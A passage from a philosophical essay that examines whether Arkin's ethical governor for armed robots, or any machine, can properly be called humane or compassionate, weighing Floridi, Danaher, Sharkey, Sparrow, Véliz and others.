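Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the inner life aside and call the result "mind-less morality". In their account, whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At the level they recommend, an agent responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its state without outside stimulus (autonomy) and can change the rules by which it does so (adaptability). It is morally good if all its actions stay within a set threshold, and evil if any of them crosses it.

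*The Ethics of Information* (Floridi, 2013) illustrates this with two agents, H and W, who look after patients in a hospital. Both record how the patients are doing, decide for themselves when to adjust things such as the temperature, and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. Then H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is software, but an observer who knows only these facts cannot tell which is which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents, because he counts anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil as one.

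The objection Floridi takes most seriously is that software cannot be responsible for what it does. He agrees that praising or blaming a program would be ridiculous. But he distinguishes responsibility, which involves deserving praise or blame, from accountability, which he uses to mean being the source of an action. He gives the example of a search-and-rescue dog, which is a source of good when it saves a life, even though the dog thinks it is playing a game.

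Floridi's account doesn't give Arkin enough support, because calling someone humane is usually praise, and Floridi's artificial agents do good without deserving praise. If a rescue dog digs a child out of the rubble because it wants its ball, it has done something wonderful for the child, and Floridi would call it a moral agent, but it has not acted out of compassion.

It isn't even clear that the governor meets Floridi's conditions. In the Robohub interview, Arkin says that his group largely kept machine learning out of the military system because they feared a robot would start generalising about targets in the field. The governor therefore cannot revise its rules during a mission, as adaptability seems to require. The guilt variable might just satisfy that condition, because after a bad strike the robot will respond differently to the same kind of target. *Ethics of Designing Artificial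 Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, is stricter. It holds that if an agent's table of rules cannot be modified, as seen from the designer's side, the agent is not a moral one and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. On this view, the fixed rules that make an armed robot more predictable also prevent it from being a moral agent.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen developed a more modest idea, functional morality, in their book *Moral Machines*. It means a machine's capacity to respond to morally relevant features of a situation, whether or not the machine feels or understands anything. Machines can have more or less of this capacity, so engineers can compare two of them without deciding what a full moral agent would be.

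Functional morality is more than harmlessness. The philosopher James Moor, in a scheme summarised by Robohub, calls a machine designed to avoid harmful effects an "implicit" ethical agent and one that can reason about ethics an "explicit" ethical agent. A blunt plastic knife from an airline meal would be an implicit agent. The knife is equally blunt whoever holds it, whereas the governor permits or blocks an attack depending on whether the target has surrendered or a hospital is nearby. The governor therefore has some functional morality, though only for the features its rules cover.

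One can accept all this and still see no reason to call the robot compassionate. Brey (2014) proposes calling artefacts "moral factors", parts of a wider arrangement of people and things that have moral implications, rather than attributing moral agency to them. An engineer could use Brey's term to report everything useful about the governor, including every feature it responds to. Arkin's group did not think function was obviously enough either. When they introduced the adaptor, they wrote that for an agent to be truly ethical, emotions "may be required at some level".

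### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

Danaher gives the most carefully defended version of the argument from conduct in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*. He writes about what people owe to robots, but much of his reasoning also applies to whether robots can be humane. According to his "ethical behaviourism", if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that has moral status, people should grant it the same status.

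Danaher's claim is about evidence. He allows that an animal's capacity to feel pain may be what gives it moral status, but argues that people can only detect this capacity through behaviour, so behaviour has to be sufficient grounds for believing in it. He applies this even to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person but has no experiences. In his view, people should treat it as they would anyone else, because they could not observe any difference.

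Applied to compassion, the argument would be that if patience and gentleness are good grounds for calling a nurse compassionate, they are equally good grounds for calling a robot compassionate when it behaves in the same way. Anyone who rejects that conclusion about the robot would have to accept that patience and gentleness were not good enough grounds in the nurse's case either.

Danaher also answers the worry that a robot might be faking. He argues that further behaviour settles whether someone is pretending, and gives the example of a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. You would have reason to think he was pretending if you saw him running up and down the street the next day, but not if he was still limping and had complained to everyone else as well.

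The governor would fail this test quickly, because it protects a funeral in a cemetery but not one in an open field. Ethical behaviourism requires consistent behaviour across many situations, and obeying the laws of war is only a small part of what compassionate people do. Danaher's standard therefore does not support Arkin's argument from compliance, although it allows that some future robot could be compassionate.

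The best objection comes from Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*. Smids argues that when people infer a feeling from behaviour, they are looking for the best explanation of that behaviour. When a kicked dog yelps and shrinks away, the best explanation is that it is in pain. A robot dog might do exactly the same, but a better explanation is that its makers designed it to simulate pain. People also know that real dogs, unlike the robot, have nerves and share an evolutionary history with humans. Smids sees no reason to ignore any of this evidence.

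In reply to an earlier form of the objection, Danaher argues that a designed origin shouldn't count against anyone. Parents may one day choose their children's genes, for example, and those children would matter as much as any others. But Smids says only that what is known about the robot dog's design explains its yelp better than pain does, not that designed things cannot feel.

Smids also accepts that behaviour is enough for judging human beings, but the premise about judging other people does not carry over to machines as easily as it seems. The patient can rely on her nurse's conduct because she already knows that he is human, with a body and upbringing broadly like her own. She does not know this about a robot, so she has to find out what is producing its conduct.

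It is easy to find out what produces the governor's behaviour, because Arkin's group published the procedure. Danaher could hardly object to consulting it, since he counts observable brain activity as behaviour and a running program is at least as observable. He and Smids should therefore reach the same verdict on this machine. Smids's objection is harder to apply to a system that has learned its behaviour, because its makers may not be able to say what produces that behaviour.

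Mistakes about compassion also have different consequences from mistakes about suffering. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot dog can suffer will mostly waste some kindness, although Smids warns that people might neglect one another for the sake of robots or even risk their lives for them. A commander who wrongly believes that a weapon is compassionate may send it into a crowded street. This is a reason to ask for more evidence that a weapon is compassionate than that a robot dog can suffer.

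### An official, a surgeon and a lucky escape

An official in charge of a detention centre might despise the people in it but follow every humane rule to the letter. The detainees get their meals, medicine and hour outside. Their treatment is humane, and they have reason to prefer him to a kind official who forgets the medicine. Still, few people would call him a humane man, partly because they suspect he would behave differently if the rules changed, or in an emergency the rules did not cover. If he went on treating the detainees well even then, year after year, calling him callous would start to look like a complaint about his private thoughts.

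The governor resembles this official at his worst. In the tests, the robot's controller proposed attacking every enemy, so the robot was like a man who asks each morning for permission to beat the prisoners and accepts the refusal. In the interview, Arkin describes another component that would improve on this by building restraint into the robot's individual behaviours.

A surgeon who feels nothing while she operates is a better example for Arkin. Her patient would not want her to be overcome with pity, and nobody thinks her less compassionate for concentrating on her work. So compassion does not require a feeling at the moment of acting, and a robot's calm is no objection to calling it compassionate. But the surgeon's concern for the patient still explains much of what she does. It may be why she agreed to a difficult operation, and why she comes back in the evening to see whether he is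 in pain. If she had never cared about any patient and operated only for the fee, people would praise her skill but would not call her compassionate. The example therefore doesn't show that calm and good results are enough for compassion.

Suppose a drone with a faulty camera mistakes a bus full of refugees for a rock and flies on. Everyone on the bus lives, though a working camera might have led to an attack. Nobody who holds a sensible version of the conduct view would call this humane, because the drone was not responding to the people. This is a problem for Floridi and Sanders's threshold, because a robot whose faults happened to keep it from harming anyone would stay within the threshold for as long as its luck lasted. Arkin mentions moral luck in the interview as a reason for the guilt variable, but good luck doesn't change the variable, so it wouldn't register how close the robot came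 to killing the refugees.

The conduct view is strongest when "conduct" includes what the machine would do in other circumstances, and when the machine spares people because of something about them. An evaluator who saw only that few civilians had died could not tell whether the reason was restraint or luck. A test of humane conduct would therefore have to vary the scene, as Danaher's observer does with the limping friend, and include situations that the rules don't cover. The scoring scheme for weapons that Arkin later helped to design partly does this, because it varies the scene and scores more than the outcome.

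## The view that "humane" misdescribes a program

Sharkey's objection to the word "humane" does not depend on how well a robot behaves. He wrote his 2012 article to argue for a ban on robots that choose and kill their own targets. He thought a major obstacle to the ban was the belief that engineers would soon make such robots behave better than soldiers. He argued that this belief came more from the language people used about robots than from anything robots could do.

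Sharkey starts with Arkin's claim that battlefield robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". He points out that Arkin did not write that people could use robots more ethically. A reader who accepts Arkin's wording has already granted that a robot can act morally well or badly, and may then suppose that it reasons about right and wrong. Sharkey calls such words Trojan horses because a reader who accepts "humane" also attributes kindness, mercy and the word's other associations to the program, though nothing in it corresponds to them.

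A description can suggest that a robot has human qualities even without using an obviously human word. Gordon Johnson, a former Pentagon official, told the *New York Times* that robots are not afraid and "don't care if the guy next to them has just been shot". Sharkey remarks that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine, but that it would sound ridiculous to say so. Marchant, Arkin and others noted in a paper that engineers can design robots without emotions that cloud their judgment, as if the emotions would otherwise be there. Sharkey also tells of a US colonel who watched a mine-clearing robot lose its legs one by one at a test range in the 1990s and stopped the test because he felt it was inhumane.

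### Ethical machines and ethical use

Sharkey's main example is a care home whose owner saves money by turning down the heating in winter, which gives elderly residents hypothermia. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat permanently set to a safe temperature. The residents are better off, but Sharkey doubts anyone would call the thermostat ethical, or accuse it of behaving unethically if somebody changed the setting. People made the moral decision when they had it installed. Similarly, a commander who adds an obligation to attack to the governor's rules has made a moral decision, but the governor has not become morally worse.

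Sharkey calls the ethical use of robots by the people who commission and deploy them "operational morality". He says a robot has "functional morality" only if it has enough agency and cognition to make moral decisions. Wallach and Allen use the second term less strictly. Even the thermostat arguably has functional morality in their sense, since it responds to cold and the cold in this home could kill someone. Sharkey can therefore deny that the governor has functional morality without contradicting them.

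Sharkey's other household comparison is weaker. Calling a robot compassionate because it follows rules, he writes, is like calling his refrigerator compassionate because it has never stopped his children from taking food when they needed it. But a refrigerator opens for anyone, whereas the governor treats different people differently. Sharkey grants that a robot can be more complex than a thermostat but thinks the difference doesn't matter, because both follow instructions that people wrote in advance. That is plausible for the governor, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could be called compassionate if nobody wrote its behaviour in advance.

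### McDermott's wishful mnemonics

Sharkey took his diagnosis from "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a 1976 essay by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. The essay ridicules sloppy habits in his field, which McDermott admitted to having himself, according to Ireson-Paine's summary. One was the use of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what the programmer would like a piece of code to do.

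In a passage quoted in *Dreams of AI alignment* (Turner, 2024), McDermott acknowledges that naming code by its purpose is usually good practice. If a programmer calls a routine SORT, anyone can check whether the list comes out in order. But a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND assumes an answer to the question at issue, which is whether the program understands anything. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

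McDermott also allowed a name that describes how the code works, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Such a name reveals the researcher's theory that understanding consists in finding intersections in a network of nodes, so other people can decide whether they believe it. He was equally hard on Conniver, a programming language he had helped to create. Its designers had used the name "contexts" for what were really multiple databases, which he called "dumb".

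### Renaming the governor's parts

Sharkey quotes the rule by which guilt disables the robot's weapons:

IF *V*guilt > *Max*guilt THEN *P*l-ethical = ∅

*P*l-ethical is the set of lethal actions open to the robot, and ∅ is the empty set, so the robot may not fire once guilt passes its maximum. With meaningless labels the rule becomes:

IF G1 > G2 THEN G3 = ∅

This gives no hint that the robot regrets anything. A name in McDermott's second style, such as EXCESS-DAMAGE-COUNT, would remind most readers of a bank card that locks after three wrong PINs. Sharkey suggests "weapons disabler". He argues that guilt requires at least an awareness of one's obligations and the ability to bear responsibility for one's actions. He compares the guilt variable to a thermostat, but it is closer to a fuse, because it stays up until an operator intervenes, whereas a thermostat turns the heating back on when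 the room cools.

Renaming "guilt" leaves intact the engineering claim that a robot which has misjudged its bombs should lose them. Arkin's group could point to their footnote about "guilt" and say that they never claimed more. But Sharkey also quotes the phrases "internal affective state of the system" and "affective processing" from Arkin's book, and these need renaming too if "guilt" is only a name.

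The label "ethical" in the rule can be examined in the same way. The governor's basic requirement is that no lethal action may belong to a set labeled "unethical", which Arkin and colleagues explain as meaning that "any lethal response must not be unethical". The label makes this sound like a guarantee of good conduct. If the set were called G4, the requirement would be that the robot takes no lethal action in G4, and readers would immediately ask who decides what goes into it.

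The objection applies less to "carnage", which refers to damage in the world and not to a state of the machine. "Estimated damage and casualties" would mean the same thing. Even so, a reader might suppose that the program can predict how many people an attack would kill, when the prototype used invented figures. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that names for measurements can be wishful too. Programs had outscored people on tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their titles, and one headline said computers were getting better than humans at reading, but the tests covered only narrow versions of those skills.

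"Conscience" is the least accurate term. It is a label for the whole design, and no variable has that name. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey describes what lies behind it as "a bunch of complex conditionals", meaning if-then statements. A soldier's conscience may lead him to refuse an order that every rule allows. The governor can block an attack that breaks its rules, but it cannot object to the rules themselves. Yet this label has spread furthest beyond the code. *Ronald C. Arkin*, a notice of Arkin's book on Just Security, a website about law and national security, describes the aim of the research as an "artificial conscience". The book's publisher, Routledge, writes that the first steps towards robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" are within reach.

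Sharkey would prefer to speak of adding "safety constraints" to armed robots. This term is much clearer than "conscience", but it is also a wishful mnemonic. Whether the constraints make anyone safer depends on the perception software and on who writes the rules, but a reader who sees "safety" may assume that someone has checked this. A vocabulary with no associations is hard to find. *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* recommends "crunching numbers" for what AI systems do, though it acknowledges that this is also a metaphor.

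Engineers may reply that such words are harmless shorthand among people who know how the program works. Mitchell answers that the shorthand can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think, too. Turner estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours of work because of suggestive terms. One of his readers objected that critics should scrutinise arguments rather than words. This reader uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average, and he sees no reason to apologise for the term unless he draws a false conclusion from it.

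This standard seems fair, and only some of Arkin's claims meet it. His argument for disarming a robot after a bad strike works just as well if "guilt" is renamed G1. But his claim that a robot exhibits compassion by obeying the laws of war depends on the word "compassion". Without it, the claim is only that the robot obeys the laws of war.

The test is harder to apply to language models, whose billions of parameters have no names. People instead apply wishful names to the output. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* reports that Kambhampati and colleagues object to "chain of thought", the usual term for the text a model produces before its answer. They call it a "wishful" analogy that gives people false confidence in what the model can do.

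### False of this program, or of every machine?

Sharkey conflates the claim that words like "humane" and "guilt" are false of Arkin's software with the claim that they could never be true of any machine. He makes only the first claim when he urges readers to make sure that "the underlying computational mechanisms actually support them", since this advice would be pointless if no mechanism could support the words. But when he calls being humane "an exclusive property of being human", he rules out every machine, whatever its mechanisms.

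The renaming test supports only the claim about Arkin's software. Suppose a neuroscientist described a remorseful man in McDermott's style, writing that his arm stops moving when activity in region G0034 passes a certain level. This description would also leave out the guilt, though the man feels it. So renaming a line of code to something that doesn't sound like guilt doesn't prove that guilt is absent. It only returns the burden of proof to whoever claims that guilt is there. McDermott allowed for this, because he accused the researcher of begging the question "until proven innocent". Arkin's group did not try to prove that their robot felt guilt.

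Sharkey's claim about every machine relies on the meaning of the word "humane", and the humane trap and the butcher's humane killer count against it. Aristotle's remarks on "healthy" in the *Metaphysics* help explain how a tool can be humane. He observes that people call many things healthy because of some connection with health, such as preserving it, producing it or being a sign of it. Food can be healthy because it keeps people well. Urine, which later philosophers made the standard example of a sign, can be healthy because it shows that someone is well.

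"Humane" seems to work in much the same way. A humane act is what a humane person does, and a humane killer is the implement such a person would choose if an animal had to die. Nobody who uses the phrase thinks the implement is kind. The governor might even be humane in this sense, if armed robots fitted with it caused less suffering than other armed robots.

The comparison with "healthy" also shows why the device sense supports less than Arkin wants to claim. Porridge and the man eating it may both be healthy, but it would be odd to say that the porridge is healthier than the man. "More humane than humans" is odd in the same way if "humane" describes the robot as a device and the soldier as a person. Arkin and colleagues avoid this problem when they write that autonomous systems could "operate more humanely" than human fighters, which one can read as a claim about how civilians would fare.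 On this reading, though, the robot resembles the butcher's implement, and any kindness belongs to the people who chose it. That is very close to Sharkey's view that people may apply technology humanely.

Unlike "humane", "compassionate" has no sense that applies to devices. Nobody calls a trap compassionate, however quickly it works. The nearest parallel is probably "compassionate leave", where the word refers to the employer's compassion in granting the leave.

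### Wittgenstein on what behaves like a human being

Ludwig Wittgenstein offers better support for the claim about every machine. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he says that only a living human being, and what resembles or behaves like one, can be said to have sensations, see or be conscious. His point is about how such words come to be used. A child learns "pain" among people who fall over, cry, hold the sore place and want comforting. The child later applies the word to others who behave in similar ways, without guessing at a hidden object that might equally be inside a stone. Wittgenstein adds that when one looks at a wriggling fly, the idea of pain seems able to apply.

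The idea of compassion hardly fits the governor. Compassionate people wince when they see an injured man, go over to him and ask the next day how he is. The governor allows or blocks an attack and reports which rule applied. On Wittgenstein's view, the problem with calling it compassionate is that there is too little in its behaviour for the word to describe, not that the word implies an unlikely theory about its inner life.

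However, this does not permanently exclude machines, because resemblance comes in degrees and a future robot might behave very much like a human being. A follower of Wittgenstein could answer that "living" is the important word, and that talk of compassion belongs to the lives of creatures that get hurt, depend on one another and die. That may be right, but it needs an argument for why being alive matters, and facts about how people use the word cannot provide one.

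Language models are a difficult case because they closely resemble people in their use of language but hardly at all in most other respects. *LLMorphism (2026)* suggests that people treat fluent replies as a sign of a mind because, for most of history, almost all open-ended, meaningful language came from humans. Wittgenstein's remark partly supports this habit, since people show much of what they think and feel by talking. It also gives a reason for caution, since a model that writes "I'm so sorry" has no face or hands with which to express sympathy.

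*AI Wellbeing (2025)* argues that, on several leading theories of mind, some psychological words already apply to language agents, programs that use a language model to form plans and keep records in English. Philosophers who follow Jerry Fodor hold that believing something means having a sentence in an inner language that plays the right part in thought and action. A language agent meets this condition, with English as its inner language. Functionalists, who define mental states by the roles they play, reach a similar result if they take those roles from everyday psychology, but may not if they require an inner constitution like that of humans.

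If this argument is sound, there is no general rule against applying psychological words to programs. But the argument may apply too widely. The governor also stores sentences, such as "the target is near a medical facility", and blocks or permits attacks because of them, yet few people would say that it believes them. One could reply that a language agent's sentences interact in many more ways. Even then, belief and desire are not enough for compassion. An assassin may believe that his victim is wounded and want something done about it without feeling any compassion.

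### Turing's forecast

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing dismissed the question of whether machines can think as too meaningless to discuss. But he predicted that by the end of the century the use of words would have changed so much that one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

The forecast came true late and only in part. People now routinely say that a chatbot is thinking. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, write that even technical experts automatically attribute human traits to technology, and they found that anthropomorphic sentences are becoming more common in the abstracts of computer science papers. But people who talk this way should still expect to be contradicted. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote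 McDermott's test with approval and object even to saying that a chatbot answers questions or makes mistakes. They recommend describing what people use a system to do. By their rule, one would say that an army uses software to block attacks on the wounded, rather than that the robot spares them.

Even if everyone came to call robots humane, that would not refute Sharkey. They might do so because they had discovered something about robots, or only because the word had come to mean less. If "humane" came to mean "causing few civilian casualties", a robot might well be humane, but the word would mislead a general who still understood it in its older sense.

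The history of the word "computer" gives Turing some support. When he was writing, it could still mean a person who did calculations for a living, and somebody in 1900 might have called computing exclusively human. Machines took over the name because they could do the work, even though nobody thinks a laptop feels boredom as a clerk did. "Humane" could pass to machines in the same way. But employers wanted only correct sums from human computers, and it is much less clear that people want only the right results from a humane soldier.

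## The view that compassion needs someone who can care

Suppose engineers built a robot nurse that comforted patients as well as the best human nurse in every situation anyone could devise. By Danaher's standard, the robot would have as good a claim to compassion as that nurse. Other philosophers would say it had no compassion, because compassion means feeling moved by someone's suffering, and the robot would feel nothing. If they are right, better behaviour alone cannot make a machine compassionate.

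### A decision about a father

Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues for this view from the nature of ethics, drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. He begins with a story about Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live for another decade in poorer health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam cannot decide, so he installs an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists. He does what it recommends and sleeps easily that night.

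Sparrow expects most readers to find this a caricature of moral reasoning. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate what a mortgage will cost, and Charles, who lets a reliable garage diagnose his car. Nobody thinks worse of Brian or Charles for this. If the garage is wrong, Charles can tell himself he acted sensibly on the information he had, but if Adam comes to think his app was wrong, he will feel remorse for his own decision.

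Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone competent can solve a mathematical or engineering problem on someone else's behalf. A moral decision belongs to the person who faces it, and taking advice does not remove that person's responsibility.
2. People can think about such a decision deeply or shallowly, compassionately or meanly. According to Gaita, these are ways of being right or wrong, not just causes of right or wrong answers.
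3. A decision can belong to someone in this way only if that person could feel remorse for it.
4. It makes sense to speak of remorse only where guilt could blight a life or forgiveness transform it, and where people can tell real remorse from a pretence.
5. Machines have no such lives, and no faces or bodies expressive enough to show the difference. No decision is therefore a decision *for* them, and they cannot act ethically.

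Sparrow does not think ethics is a matter of opinion, since Adam cannot make his choice right just by approving of it. Gaita's step in the argument matters most for compassion. If deciding compassionately is part of deciding well, a machine that reaches the same verdict has still left something out, whereas if compassion were only something that tends to produce good decisions, a machine could produce them by other means. If Adam's father could be consulted, he might care more about the verdict than about whether it was reached with compassion.

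In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) replies by changing the story so that Adam has an AI companion, Hal, which has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed and running out of time, and he considers tossing a coin. Hal works out that he needs advice and offers it. On reflection, Adam agrees that Hal is best placed to help, knowing that he will have to live with the result.

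This Adam seems less foolish, which suggests that the problem in the original story was that he used the app thoughtlessly. Sparrow could agree, since he accepts that asking for advice is sometimes a way of taking a decision seriously. But Hal works from Adam's values, and Gogoshin concedes that it doesn't need any of its own. An accurate prediction also isn't always good advice. For example, Hal might correctly predict that Adam will choose whatever gets him out of the hospital soonest.

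Gogoshin also argues that Hal might itself become a moral agent. People usually know what they ought to do but fail to do it through selfishness, impulsiveness or inattention, and a machine might be better at following its own advice. Remorse may be only the human way of noticing what matters and acting on it. This challenges Sparrow's third step, which he supports mainly by appealing to what readers find intelligible. However, Gogoshin suggests that a machine might "be moved by" moral significance without being capable of remorse, and Sparrow doubts that a machine can be moved by anything. Gogoshin is only cautiously optimistic, and grants that it is naive to presuppose that machines can be moral.

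### Faces and lives

Sparrow also explains why moral advice from a machine carries so little weight. The same remark can be profound when an admirable person makes it and banal when printed on a tea towel. When a widow tells a newly bereaved man that the first year is the worst, her words mean more than the same words on a greetings card. Listeners look to a speaker's life, tone of voice and expression to judge whether the speaker stands behind the words. Sparrow thinks that nothing comparable could distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, and that neither term therefore applies to machines.

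Gogoshin answers that someone might rightly decide to live by a message on a tea towel while knowing nothing about who wrote it. That is true, but it shows more about the value of the message than about the towel. Sparrow already allows that a machine could give ethical advice in the way a book can.

Sparrow's demand for an expressive face and body is harder to defend, because it seems to exclude some people. Parkinson's disease can leave a caring person with a face that hardly moves. In the 1990s a stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, and he dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid. Its readers don't doubt that a person was behind the words. Sparrow could reply that he asks only for expressive capacities similar to those of human beings, not identical ones, and that Bauby's life gave his words their weight. But that reply would make the life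 the real requirement, and the face only the usual way of learning about it.

A machine might acquire something like such a life by spending decades among the same people. Sparrow suspects that if a machine won a place alongside people in their daily lives, it would be unclear whether it was a machine. This makes the claim in his title easier to defend than it looks, because if anything that passed the test would no longer count as a machine, no machine could pass it.

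Sparrow also disagrees with Danaher about how people know what others feel. Danaher treats a nurse's kind behaviour as evidence of her state of mind. Sparrow, following Wittgenstein, replies that people do not normally infer feelings from evidence. At a funeral, they see the grief in the widow's face, and they would wonder whether the tears were real only in a special setting such as a theatre. Sparrow thinks that with a machine this doubt never goes away, however much output it produces. That may be true of most people now, but children who grow up with robots might feel no such doubt. To show that they were mistaken, Sparrow would need to point to something about the robots, not just to how people respond to them.

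### Killing and respect

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that attacking someone on a battlefield requires a relation between persons, and that an autonomous weapon may be unable to provide it.

Sparrow first concedes to Arkin that autonomous weapons might identify targets more reliably than people do when the targets are submarines, aircraft or tanks. These are much easier to tell from civilian objects than fighters in a city are, and there are often few civilians near them. He also finds Arkin persuasive on how badly soldiers behave in war. But he doubts that a robot could recognise when a damaged ship or a wounded man is no longer a threat, and he denies that doing better than soldiers is enough. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by saying that others kill three. Even so, Sparrow concludes that worries about accuracy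 do not rule out every use of these weapons.

Sparrow's own objection would apply even to a robot that made no mistakes. It comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever one intentionally does to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject", even in war. On Sparrow's reading, a soldier who considers whether the man ahead is a civilian is acknowledging that the man may have a right not to be attacked. Even if the soldier then decides to kill him, the soldier has treated him as a person. When a robot selects the target, nobody has treated him as a person in this way.

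Sparrow acknowledges that this argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relation is between the people it kills and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows who is there, and a landmine kills whoever sets it off. If people can use those weapons with respect for the enemy, they should be able to use a robot that way too, though Sparrow adds that many people are also uneasy about landmines. The objection would be strongest against a machine with enough agency to come between the officer and the victim, but not enough to treat the victim as a person. Sparrow thinks some weapons under development will have no agency at all.

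For these simpler weapons, Sparrow bases his argument on what a killing expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead person's humanity. What counts as contempt, or as humane treatment of a prisoner, depends partly on convention. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill, and he interprets this hostility as a widespread feeling that sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". He thinks conventions help determine what fulfils the duty to respect an enemy, though the duty itself is not a convention.

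Conventions can change, however, and vary from place to place. People who have seen frightened soldiers shoot their way through a village might think it more considerate to send a robot. Sparrow discusses a similar claim, that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, and replies that people choosing between two threats have not freely consented to either. He is right about consent, but their preference would still be some evidence of which treatment they found worse. The hostility in the survey might also come from fear of malfunctions rather than any view about respect. Sparrow calls the case from convention "(much) weaker" than critics of these weapons might like, though strong enough to support a treaty against them.

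In this version of the argument, the disrespect lies in the commander's choice of weapon. If the argument succeeds, it justifies a ban, but it doesn't show whether a machine could ever have compassion.

### Whether anything matters to a machine

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) gives a more direct reason to think that a machine is not someone who can care. She imagines moral zombies, who give to charity and stand up for the weak exactly as good people do but feel nothing. She argues that they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms are not either, because both lack sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to experience pleasure and pain.

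In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz denies that the woman's discomfort is a reason for the robot to help. The robot is following an instruction, without any desire to relieve her or any idea what aching arms feel like. In her view, a moral reason has to matter to the one who acts on it, and nothing matters to something that cannot feel. The "values" of an unfeeling AI would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

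This is a fair description of Arkin's guilt formula, which weights unexpected casualties twice as heavily as unexpected damage to buildings. The robot would have worked just as smoothly with the two weights swapped. A person who suddenly minded damaged buildings twice as much as dead civilians would be in a very strange state, and the change would need an explanation.

Véliz takes her account of moral motivation from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move people to act morally. On this account, someone about to hurt another person imagines the injury, remembers what pain is like and flinches. Véliz does not require the remembered pain to match the other person's, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

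Some of Véliz's other evidence is dated. She wrote that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons, and that a killer robot could not become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its actions. Users of current language models often change a model's behavior by giving it a reason in plain English. Véliz could reply that the reason still does not matter to the model, but her argument would then depend entirely on the claim about feeling.

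That claim also has to be stated carefully, or it will exclude some human beings. Véliz writes that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires experience of pain, yet a few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and it would be absurd to conclude that they cannot be compassionate. She could say that they know suffering from grief, fear or loneliness, which seems right and fits what she says about childbirth. The requirement then becomes quite loose, but it still excludes anything that has never felt anything at all.

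A functionalist would object that a machine is a moral agent if it responds properly to moral reasons and changes its behaviour when criticised. Véliz answers that engineers may never build such a machine, and that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who make and use them escape blame. Misplaced blame is a real danger and a reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but it isn't evidence that they are not. Her case against counting a machine that behaved like a good person as a moral agent therefore rests on the premise that caring requires feeling, which some theories of compassion deny. She allows that robots might one day have values of their own, but only if they became sentient, which might require something like a living body.

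### The comparison with psychopaths

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, compared "empathetic" AI to psychopathy in a 2024 article for The Conversation. A psychopath may read other people's feelings well and be indifferent to them. She defines genuine empathy by three conditions. The empathiser must feel what the other person's emotion is like, must feel it because the other person does, and must be at least dimly aware that it is the other's. The last condition excludes a small child who cries only because another child is crying. She argues that machines fail the first condition because they do not know what it is like to feel anything. They can still recognise emotions and imitate empathy, and companies can use this to manipulate people.

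Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines how far AI agents resemble psychopaths. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with a long criminal record, who wrote that there was a whole range of emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". This understandably reminds people of a program that has learned about grief from text. Nerantzi finds that psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and can both pursue goals efficiently. She has in mind controlled, strategic psychopaths who might do well in a company, not impulsive ones.

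Psychopaths and AI systems lack moral emotions for very different reasons. A psychopath is a conscious human being who can feel pleasure and pain and could in principle have had moral emotions. Nerantzi writes that, as far as anyone can show, an AI system feels nothing. Misselhorn adds that designers choose a machine's purposes, whereas psychopaths choose their own. These differences make the comparison misleading as a warning. People fear psychopaths because they want things for themselves and do not care who gets hurt. The ethical governor has no desires, and a machine that simulates empathy need not be pursuing anything worse than its instructions.

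Misselhorn's definition is also too narrow to settle whether a machine could be compassionate. A father comforting a child who is terrified of a harmless spider may feel none of her terror, but he cares that she is frightened and does something about it, which is enough for compassion. To show that machines lack compassion as well as empathy, Misselhorn needs the broader claim that they feel nothing at all.

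The view does exclude some human beings, and Véliz accepts this. She agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that psychopaths are not full moral agents, because they do not appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons. Nerantzi cites studies in which psychopaths failed to distinguish hurting someone from breaking a convention such as not talking in class. If this inability excuses them from moral responsibility, it becomes harder to justify punishing them like other offenders. Anyone who thinks that a cold but intelligent psychopath is fully to blame for a murder needs another reason to deny that an equally intelligent machine could be. This uncomfortable consequence concerns blame and moral understanding, and does not imply that psychopaths matter less or that other people may mistreat them.

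### The Vatican on empathy and the body

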